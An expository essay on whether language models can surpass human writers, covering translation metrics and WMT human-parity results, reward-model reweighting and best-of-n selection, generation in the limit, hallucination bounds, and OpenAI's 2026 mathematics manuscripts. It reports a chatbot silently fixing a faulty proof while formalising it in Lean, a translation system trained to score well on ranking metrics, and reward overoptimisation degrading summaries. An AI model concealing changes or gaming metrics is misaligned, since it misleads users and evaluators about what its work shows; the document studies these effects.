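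When a problem has a definite final answer, a program can generate many solutions and pick the most common answer instead of choosing token by token. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model towards its own majority answers. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the majority answer changed from wrong to right three times as often as from right to wrong, so some mistakes became more firmly established. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) looks for ways to correct such mistakes. In one example, the majority answer among a model's 16 samples for a mathematics question was 9, but seven of eight programs the model wrote returned 83, so the method replaced the 9 with 83. Samples from one model can share a mistake, just as people can, and taking more samples of the same kind won't fix it.

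The loss of variety may not show up in average scores. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test of Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. With the temperature set to zero, Centaur became much more repetitive. Its average performance was similar to people's, but its results fell into two groups.

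Repetition is a minor problem for a chess program but a much bigger one for a writer. A strong reply remains strong however many times the program has played it, and different opponents will lead the program into different positions, whereas a reader gets nothing new from a second copy of the same poem.

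## Translations and summaries rated against human references

Researchers who build translation software have long scored it by how closely its output matches a human translation of the same text, because a piece of writing has no result to look up, as a chess game does. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. BLEU calculates what share of the machine's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occurs in the human translation, called the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty for output that is too short. A copy of the reference scores 100, the maximum, so the person who wrote the reference gets a perfect score by construction.

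The German sentence "Der Zug kommt um halb acht an" means that the train arrives at 7:30. "Halb acht" is literally "half eight", which translators who learned British English can easily take for 8:30. Suppose the human translator makes that mistake.

| Translation | Correct? | Shares of matching runs (1, 2, 3 and 4 words) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train arrives at half past eight (the reference) | No | 7/7, 6/6, 5/5, 4/4 | 100 |
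| The train arrives at half past seven | Yes | 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 | 81 |
| The train gets in at 7:30 | Yes | 3/6, 1/5, 0/4, 0/3 | 0 |

Both correct translations score lower than the wrong one. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so one sentence without a matching triple has little effect on the overall score. They can also add more references, but this only adds more human versions that count as right.

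Newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict people's ratings, and many take the original sentence as input as well as the reference. They depend less on exact wording, but a bad reference can still distort their scores. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, deliberately damaged references and checked how the scores of a fixed set of translations changed. No metric reliably detected when a wrong name replaced the right one. XCOMET and MetricX, the two best metrics, scored a translation higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one about a quarter of the time. Such errors changed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems.

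### Human parity, claimed and retested

The alternative is to have people rate the human translation alongside the machine's without knowing which is which, so that the human translation has no guaranteed advantage.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., Microsoft, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored one sentence at a time from 0 to 100, and by this definition Microsoft's system reached parity with professional translators. The definition is lenient, since a small experiment is less likely than a large one to find a significant difference.

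Two groups re-examined the same translations within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the human and machine versions directly. The translators showed no clear preference when judging the accuracy of isolated sentences. When they saw whole documents, they chose the human version about half the time, the machine version a little over a third of the time, and called the rest ties. Raters who see one sentence at a time can't notice when a system translates the same name in two different ways, because each translation looks fine by itself.

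Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the Chinese source sentences had been translated from English. Such sentences tend to be simpler than original Chinese and easier to translate back into English. On sentences first written in Chinese, raters scored the human translations higher than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than other raters did.

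The pattern recurred with later systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professionals mark every error in output from the 2020 shared task at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, whereas the conference's crowd workers had ranked the translations very differently. One early claim held up better. In *Transforming machine translation* (2020), Popel, Tomkova and colleagues had raters judge Czech translations of English news alongside the surrounding document. The raters thought the system preserved the meaning better than a professional agency did, but found the agency's Czech more fluent.

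### Professional translators in the WMT rankings

WMT's organisers enter human translations as if they were another competing system. Kim and colleagues collected the results for the language pairs in which professionals had marked errors in both the human and machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation came first in five of six pairs. In 2024, it came first in none of three. It was second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish. The two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the human passages contained at least one marked error.

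The 2025 evaluation was larger and was designed to be harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 16 language pairs, using texts originally written in the source language. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a program to select the passages likely to be hardest to translate. Most raters marked the errors in the translation of a passage of roughly 100 words, with the rest of the document available, and then scored the translation from 0 to 100.

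Human translations were available for 15 of the 16 language pairs and ranked first or tied for first in six. In the other nine, at least one machine did significantly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was the best or joint-best machine in 14 of the 16 pairs.

| Pair | Human score | Best machine score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
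| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

A range such as 9–12 means that a significance test couldn't distinguish between those places. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each pair had its own raters.

These machines outperformed one hired translator or agency per language pair, which is a modest standard. Kocmi and colleagues note that the agencies' work did not go through the editing that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Gemini translates into Russian better than the best Russian translators.

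The raters were not very consistent either. Agreement, measured as the correlation between raters on a shared set of passages, ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. The low agreement weakens the finding that ten systems beat the human in Chinese, but agreement was also low for Japanese (0.28), where the human won. Raters of Ukrainian spent an average of 23 seconds on each passage, barely enough time to read the original, let alone the translation.

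A translation researcher reexamined 40 of the English documents and nine of their Serbian translations. The official raters had left some nonexistent words unmarked, and had marked whole passages as wrong only because they used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. In the reexamination, the human translation did somewhat better than in the official results, but Gemini still had fewer errors and a higher score.

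The researcher also marked passages that were exceptionally natural in Serbian without losing the meaning. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. The highest share, 5.7%, came from GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also had errors in nearly 10% of its words. Error counts don't measure this quality, so a plain translation with no errors scores the same as a brilliant one. The best possible score is therefore zero errors, which is a limit on the method even though it doesn't cap scores at the human level.

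*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conference's 2026 human ratings and found that translations people wrote from scratch were back in first place by average rating, out of 44 entries. But the human entries covered only six of the 16 language pairs, and three of those were English into Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where humans had already won the year before. The entries also didn't all cover the same passages, so Kanojia and colleagues treat the overall order as descriptive.

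A second kind of human entry, machine output that a person had corrected, came eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did, because a software manual could contribute dozens of passages and a video transcript only one. According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), its language-model judge ranked the two human entries in the opposite order, with the corrected machine output first and the translations from scratch in the middle of the table. The judge may have given higher scores for polish, or it may overrate translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output usually does. The human ratings support the second explanation.

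The references have also changed. WMT (2026) told entrants in its automatic scoring task that any references would be machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. Matching such a reference perfectly therefore no longer means writing as a human would.

### Summaries that readers preferred to the originals

Developers can use raters' choices to train a model as well as to compare finished systems. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), was an influential early demonstration. It used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary labelled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read".

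The researchers first trained a model to imitate these summaries. They then showed people pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better, collecting more than 60,000 such comparisons. From the answers they trained a second network, the reward model, to give each summary a score, $r(x)$. The scores were meant to predict people's choices through the formula

$$\Pr(\text{a rater prefers } x \text{ to } y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

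Finally, they trained the summariser to write summaries with high scores, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model that only imitated people.

A perfect imitator of the Reddit authors would win half of its comparisons with them. The large model trained only to imitate them won 43%. A model a tenth of its size that was also trained on the comparisons won 61%. The biggest model with this training, at 6.7 billion parameters, won about 70%, or about 65% after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries.

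The human summaries in this comparison came from forum users summing up their own posts for free. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Tianyi Zhang, Faisal Ladhak and colleagues (2024) argued that the references in the usual news datasets were also so poor that earlier comparisons had underestimated people, and they hired freelance writers to summarise the articles. The model had clearly beaten the forum users, but raters judged the best model's summaries in this study to be only about as good as the freelancers', though the freelancers paraphrased more and the model copied more.

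Translation has the same gap between imitating people and doing the job well. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues call it a mismatch between task and data in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2025). They trained translation models on preferences too, using an automatic quality score instead of human raters.

### Human text reweighted by reward

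We can work out exactly what distribution this kind of training aims at. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text, as before. A real project has to start from a model's approximation to $P$, but the algebra is the same. Training tries to find the $Q$ that maximises

$$J(Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The first term is the average reward of what the model writes. The second is the KL divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, in nats, multiplied by a number $\beta$ that sets the price of departing from human text. Now define

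$$Q^*(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms of $Q^*$ and substituting for $r(x)$ gives

$$J(Q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{Q^*(x)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $Q$, and the sum in the second is the KL divergence of $Q$ from $Q^*$, so $J$ is highest when $Q=Q^*$. The target is therefore the distribution of human text with each probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

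Suppose people write only two texts, a good one with probability 0.1 and an ordinary one with probability 0.9, and raters prefer the good one three times out of four. By the formula for raters' choices, the good text's reward is higher by $\ln 3$. If $\beta$ is 1/4, its odds are multiplied by $e^{4\ln 3}=3^4=81$, from 1/9 to 9, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Writer | Share of good texts | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
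|---|---|---|---|---|
| People as a group | 10% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| The reweighted target | 90% | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Always writes the good text | 100% | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Humanity scores lowest of the three. Shah's theorem still applies, since nothing can match $Q^*$ better than $Q^*$ itself, but no human population produces $Q^*$, so a model can get closer to it than people do. The target still contains $P$, which keeps the output recognisably human. It differs from the sharpening that helped the chess models because it raises the probability of texts that raters like rather than texts that people write most often.

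The reweighting also exaggerates the majority's preference. In the example, a quarter of the judgments favoured the ordinary text. If those judgments came from readers with different tastes, the chance that these readers get the text they like falls from 90% to 10%. With $\beta$ at 1/10, the factor would be $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and they would get it about once in 6,600 tries.

A text with probability zero under $P$ stays at zero whatever factor multiplies it, so the target still excludes an article better than anyone would ever write. In practice the exclusion is much weaker, because the language model that training starts from gives every text a nonzero probability. Reward can therefore raise the probability of texts that no person would have produced, whether they are improvements or nonsense.

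### Picking the best of many drafts

A program can also use a reward without further training by drawing $n$ texts from the model and keeping the one with the highest score. In the two-text example, the probability that all $n$ texts are ordinary is $0.9^n$, which falls below 10% at $n=22$. Drawing 22 texts therefore gives about a 90% chance of at least one good text, and almost the same distribution as the factor of 81.

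The two methods give different results in other cases. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so it would choose the good text just as often if raters only slightly preferred it. It also can't multiply any text's probability by more than $n$, because the text has only $n$ chances to be drafted. To have a 90% chance of drafting a text whose probability is one in a million, the program would need about 2.3 million drafts.

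That limit makes a rare masterpiece unlikely to be chosen, but it also protects against errors in the reward. Suppose the model in the example could also produce, one time in a billion, nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores at 5.7. With $\beta$ at 1/4, reweighting would give that nonsense about half of the total probability, while best-of-22 would choose it at most 22 times in a billion.

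The safeguard fails if bad texts are common among the drafts, as Kanojia and colleagues found. They needed stand-ins for human references at WMT 2026, so they used seven models to produce up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents, and at first used automatic metrics to choose among them. Language-identification software flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were in Indonesian, which the software had mistaken for Malay, but the rest included 51 translations from English that should have been in Kazakh and were in Russian. The Russian texts were fluent, and some had the best score of any version of the document. None of the metrics checks whether a translation is in the intended language.

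Subtracting points for the wrong language removed all of these documents from the final selection. Only the human ratings revealed a less obvious error. The selection metric, MetricX, gave its best average score to TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model, but human raters gave the selected TranslateGemma translations an average of 54, compared with 81 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The selected translations from Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored within about two points of the strongest systems in the competition, while those from smaller open models scored 14 to 17 points below those systems.

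### The judge as the new limit

These failures support the general objection that preference training replaces the human writer with the human judge, or with a program that imitates one. A quality that the judge can't perceive earns no reward. Under the formula for $Q^*$, if two texts get the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in $P$. A model could then write as well as its judge can appreciate, but beyond that point it would go back to imitating people.

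Training a model harder to maximise a flawed reward model's scores can also make its writing worse. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisers with smaller and smaller penalties for departing from the model they started from. At first, people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. As the penalties shrank further, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, and eventually the summaries the reward model scored highest were the ones people liked least.

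In WMT's 2025 results, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) had warned that those rankings might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among their own outputs. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had gone further and trained it to score well on a larger version of one of the ranking's metrics and on a judge of the same type as another. Human raters ranked it fifth for Icelandic, with 63 points, compared with 78 for Gemini and 87.5 for the human translator.

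Yet the same system also supports the usual reply that judging can be easier than writing. A person who couldn't write a good Czech version of an English story may still see which of two versions reads better. Raters scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above the professional translation in seven of the 15 language pairs, including Czech, Russian and Chinese. Training on the metrics was only one part of how its developers built it, so it can't explain the whole result, but the metrics' flaws evidently didn't keep the system below the level of the humans it had learned from.

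Asking for comparisons makes judging easier still. *FiRE* (2026) had people compare Chinese translations from six systems two at a time, and found that the judges agreed strongly with each other. The paper attributes this to the method, since deciding which of two texts is better on a stated criterion is simpler than giving one text a mark. Automatic judges are improving too. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that its judge's scores had a correlation of 0.744 with human scores for individual passages at WMT 2026, slightly above the top official entry, and were far more consistent than those of human annotators. However, these results were reported by the judge's own developers, who also built a translation model, and a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring longer translations.

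How much easier judging is also depends on how good the candidates are. Kanojia and colleagues' three metrics agreed closely with each other over all the drafts, mostly because they could separate usable translations from broken ones. But on people's ratings from 2025, the best of the three picked the translation people preferred only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall is probably noise in the human ratings.

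A judge who is right 58% of the time adds little in the example with two texts. If 10% of drafts are good, 1% of pairs contain two good texts and 18% contain one. A perfect judge would choose the good text from every mixed pair, raising the share of good texts among those chosen from 10% to 19%. The 58% judge would raise it to 11.4%.

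## Proofs and factual statements, where text can be checked

For some kinds of text, nobody has to ask readers which version they prefer. A proof either establishes its theorem or has a gap, and a date of birth is right or wrong whoever writes it down. For such texts, we can replace the human-defined target with a set $V$ of valid texts, and score a writer by the share of its output that belongs to the set:

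$$Q(V)=\sum_{x\in V}Q(x).$$

A writer who never produces an invalid text gets the maximum score of 1. Humans can score lower because they make mistakes. Suppose people write three proofs of a theorem, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A has a gap. People as a group score 0.5. A program that always writes D, a correct proof that no human has found, scores 1.

Validity distinguishes D from gibberish, whereas the human-defined target gives both a probability of zero. But a model can't learn the whole set of valid proofs by copying, since the set includes proofs that nobody has written.

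### Learning to write valid text from examples

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) asks whether a program that sees only valid examples can learn to write new ones. The setting involves no probabilities. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the correct proofs in a formal system. The program has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, and an adversary secretly picks one as the true language. The adversary then shows the program strings from that language one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every string in it.

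After each example, the program has to write a string from the true language that the adversary hasn't shown yet. It can check whether a string belongs to a candidate, but nobody tells it which candidate is the true one or whether its outputs were valid. It succeeds if everything it writes from some point on is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

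This is surprising because a program often can't work out which language is the true one, as Mark Gold showed in 1967. Suppose each candidate is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that goes up forever. Some sequences have a first number, and others also go down forever. Once a program has seen 10 and 13, it can safely write 16, 19, 22 and so on, because every candidate that contains 10 and 13 contains those too.

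Naming the sequence is much harder. The adversary can show 0, 1, 2 and so on until the program guesses "everything from 0 up". It then shows −1 and continues upwards until the program guesses "everything from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. If the program fails to make the expected guess at some stage, the adversary keeps counting, and the program never names the right sequence. If the program always makes the expected guess, the adversary lists every integer, and the program is wrong infinitely many times.

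Generation can fail if it uses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples. That candidate may contain the whole true language and other strings as well, in which case no example will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore chooses narrower candidates. After $t$ examples, it searches the first $t$ candidates for those that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits, and it uses the last one it finds.

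Suppose that the list contains, in order, the positive whole numbers, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4, and that the true language is the multiples of 2. The program writes the smallest number in its chosen candidate that neither it nor the adversary has produced.

| Example shown | Candidate the program uses | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Positive whole numbers | 1 | No |
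| 24 | Multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
| 8 | Multiples of 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 16 | Multiples of 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | Multiples of 2 | 6 | Yes |

Everything the algorithm outputs is valid from the third example on. The 8 rules out the multiples of 3, so the true language now lies inside every earlier candidate that still fits. Any later candidate that the algorithm uses must then lie inside the true language, so switching to the multiples of 4 did no harm even though it was the wrong answer. The same thing eventually happens on any list, because only finitely many candidates come before the true one, and each either contains the whole true language or lacks a string that the adversary will have to show.

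### Validity versus breadth

The algorithm gives up variety to achieve this. An infinite list might include, for every finite set of even numbers, a candidate made up of those numbers and all the multiples of 1,000. One of these candidates fits whatever even numbers the adversary has shown, so the algorithm may end up writing only multiples of 1,000. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early mistakes to hallucination, a language model's plausible falsehoods, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a small part of what it should.

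A very cautious program could write only multiples of 12, which all four candidates on the list contain. It would need no examples and make no mistakes, but it would never write 2.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every successful method must sacrifice breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) showed that, for a large family of language models, validity and full breadth are incompatible on most lists where naming the true language is impossible. If a program could write every unseen string of the true language and nothing else, its possible outputs and the examples together would make up exactly that language. We could then use them to identify the language, which Gold proved impossible. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with its own definition of breadth.

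Full breadth is a strict standard, though. A program that could write every even number except 2 would fail it, so the theorem doesn't imply that valid writing has to be dull. The theorem also assumes that the program receives only valid examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that a program can achieve both validity and breadth on any countable list if it also receives strings labelled as invalid. Ordinary human text rarely comes with such labels, but a proof checker can supply as many as a developer wants.

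### Why a model trained on true statements writes false ones

Real language models do learn probabilities, and this can lead them to write falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by assuming the training distribution $P$ contains only valid text, so $P(V)=1$. Any false statements must then come from the model.

Suppose the target consists of statements giving the birthdays of 1,000 people, with each person equally likely to come up. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training text covers 500 of the people. Birthdays can't be inferred from names, so the model does best on the other 500 by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates. It is then wrong about those people 364 times in 365, so 49.9% of all its statements are false.

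The paper's general result links such errors to a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is valid. Let $E$ be the set of plausible false statements. Draw half of the test statements from $P$ and half evenly from $E$, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Call the statements above this threshold $A$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test statements that this method gets wrong. Then

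$$Q(E)\;\ge\;2\varepsilon-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|Q(A)-P(A)|.$$

The proof is short. The method goes wrong on true statements below the threshold and on false statements above it, so

$$2\varepsilon=\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)+\frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|}.$$

Each false statement in $A$ has probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the last term is at most the model's total probability on those statements. The other term, $1-P(A)$, is at most $1-Q(A)+\delta$, where $1-Q(A)$ is the model's total probability on statements below the threshold. The true statements below the threshold contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to that total, and false statements contribute the rest. Adding the two terms gives the bound.

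In the birthday example, the method labels every false statement correctly but mislabels the 500 true ones that the model never learned, so $\varepsilon$ is one quarter. The model assigns half of its probability to the 500 dates it learned, as the target does, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 50% minus 1/364, or 49.7%, just below the true figure of 49.9%.

Training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model that gave the statements in $A$ too much or too little probability overall could lower its cross-entropy just by rescaling. A writer can avoid the errors only by moving away from the target:

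| Writer | Extra bits to predict a statement | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses evenly when it doesn't know | 4.26 | 49.9% |
| Writes "I don't know" when it doesn't know | infinite | 0% |

A writer that matched the target exactly would produce no falsehoods, but this isn't possible in practice because the other 500 birthdays can't be worked out from the 500 given. Of the two writers that are possible, the one that guesses predicts far better than the one that admits ignorance, but is far less truthful. For the writer that admits ignorance, $\delta$ is one half, so the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. The paper also criticises benchmarks that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, since they too reward guessing. None of the three popular language models tested in the paper gave the right title or year for Kalai's own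 dissertation.

The bound depends on how hard the facts are to learn, but not on next-token prediction or the model's internal workings. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones and $\varepsilon$ is small, whereas birthdays follow no pattern.

In an earlier framework, Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a fact as any statement that could occur in the documents the training text comes from, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. Human text still defines the target, so every new proof would count as a hallucination. In the 2025 paper, $V$ can include valid statements that never occur in the training text.

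### What the error-free assumption leaves out

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* assumes error-free training text to show that errors would arise even in the best case, though it acknowledges that real training text contains errors and half-truths. The assumption also affects whether a model can be more accurate than a perfect copy of human writing. If 20% of human articles contain a false statement, so would 20% of the perfect copy's articles, however much it had learned.

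Removing every article that contains an error would narrow the target distribution, just as selecting texts by quality does. If $P(V)$ is the share of articles without errors, the divergence of people in general from this target would be $\log_2(1/P(V))$, or 0.32 bits when $P(V)$ is 0.8. A model that matched the target would be more accurate than people in general, but this advantage would come from whoever removed the errors. Without that filtering, the model would have to identify the false examples itself. Sharpening can help if the mistakes are scattered, but not if most writers repeat the same myth.

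Even the filtered target gives a new proof no credit, whereas the set $V$ gives it full credit.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is a good test of this definition, because researchers keep lists of questions they can't answer and a computer can check some of the answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts of new results by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families, where a family might include several proofs of one result or some of its consequences. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

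Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to International Business Times, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the proofs without a formal check might contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

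Independent checking of OpenAI's collection of mathematics papers has been slow. Press accounts up to late November describe corrections and experts' expectations, but no finished reviews of particular results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be right or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, and worries most about results without a Lean proof. A panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the collection but has not endorsed the findings.

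The evidence is therefore much stronger for the formalised results than for the others. If even a few of them are what they seem, the model has written valid texts that no human had managed to write, which is superhuman on a clear measure. It is harder to say how superhuman the model is. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and 372 is about 9% of that. But this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to also release the problems that the model failed to solve.

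It is also uncertain whether people had tried hard to solve all of these problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suspected that the model had generated them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. Answering a question that nobody had asked is much weaker evidence of superhuman ability than solving a problem that has defeated experts for decades.

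### What a proof checker certifies

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the system's axioms. Someone still has to check that this theorem is the one people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved.

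Even with the right theorem, the accompanying paper may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When the researchers asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the original proof would have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

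This can happen because the usual procedure keeps revising the Lean version until the checker accepts it, and the checker never compares that version with the paper. If the written argument is wrong, the program can finish only by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, which it had announced in September. OpenAI claims that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In one lemma, the paper claims to control a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments.

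The researchers don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check the paper themselves.

A checker also can't establish who had an idea first. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, and the Lean proof would be equally valid whoever is right.

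Some readers of the October papers had trouble following them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

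### Valid texts that still need a judge

Validity alone is also too easy to achieve. A program that writes 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on will produce new true theorems forever without a mistake, so it scores 1. Requiring an answer to a particular open question prevents this, and is why the mathematical results are impressive. But two correct proofs of the same theorem still get the same score, even if one takes five pages and introduces a method others can use, while the other takes 500 pages and nobody can follow it. Preferring the first requires readers' judgments, which brings back all the problems of rated quality.

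Most prose doesn't have a validity test. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that learning to spot invalid text from valid examples alone is as hard as identifying the true language from a list of candidates, which is impossible for most lists. A detector can succeed if experts also label examples of invalid text. Experts can check a birthday by looking it up, but they would have to agree on what makes a eulogy or short story invalid before they could label one.

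Barnett's example of an expert's article lies somewhere in between. A fact-checker could verify its dates and figures one by one, and a model that got more of them right than any expert would have superhuman accuracy. But the article's value also depends on which facts the author chose and how they fit together. A hundred true sentences would pass the same check even if they were in random order or had been picked to mislead.

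## Future writers, imagined writers and the web after 2022

Most prose has no validity test, but a distribution of writing might still serve as the target if it covered more writers than the people who write now. Barnett already had a wider group in mind in the 2022 exchange. His true distribution included articles that nobody has written and texts on "other internets elsewhere in the multiverse", a phrase he meant only as an abstraction.

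Adding extra internets to the target changes who matches it best. In the three-text world, people write A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the target gives equal weight to this internet and to a second one, where people write A 10% of the time, B 30% and D 60%, and D is better than the other three texts. The combined target gives A, B and D 30% each and C 10%. The first internet's people now have a divergence $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ of 0.57 bits from the target, and their $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite because they never write D. A program that picks each of the four texts equally often matches the target better, with divergences of 0.13 and 0.10 bits respectively.

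Shah's theorem still holds, but the unbeatable X is now the two populations combined. The result also depends entirely on what we assume people on the second internet write. If they wrote gibberish instead of D, every number would stay the same.

### Fisher's imaginary population

Statisticians have worked with imaginary populations for a century. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, treated data as a random sample from "a hypothetical infinite population". He explained that a die's one-in-six chance of landing on five means that exactly one sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives, with the die in its original condition. Six million real throws need not include exactly one million fives.

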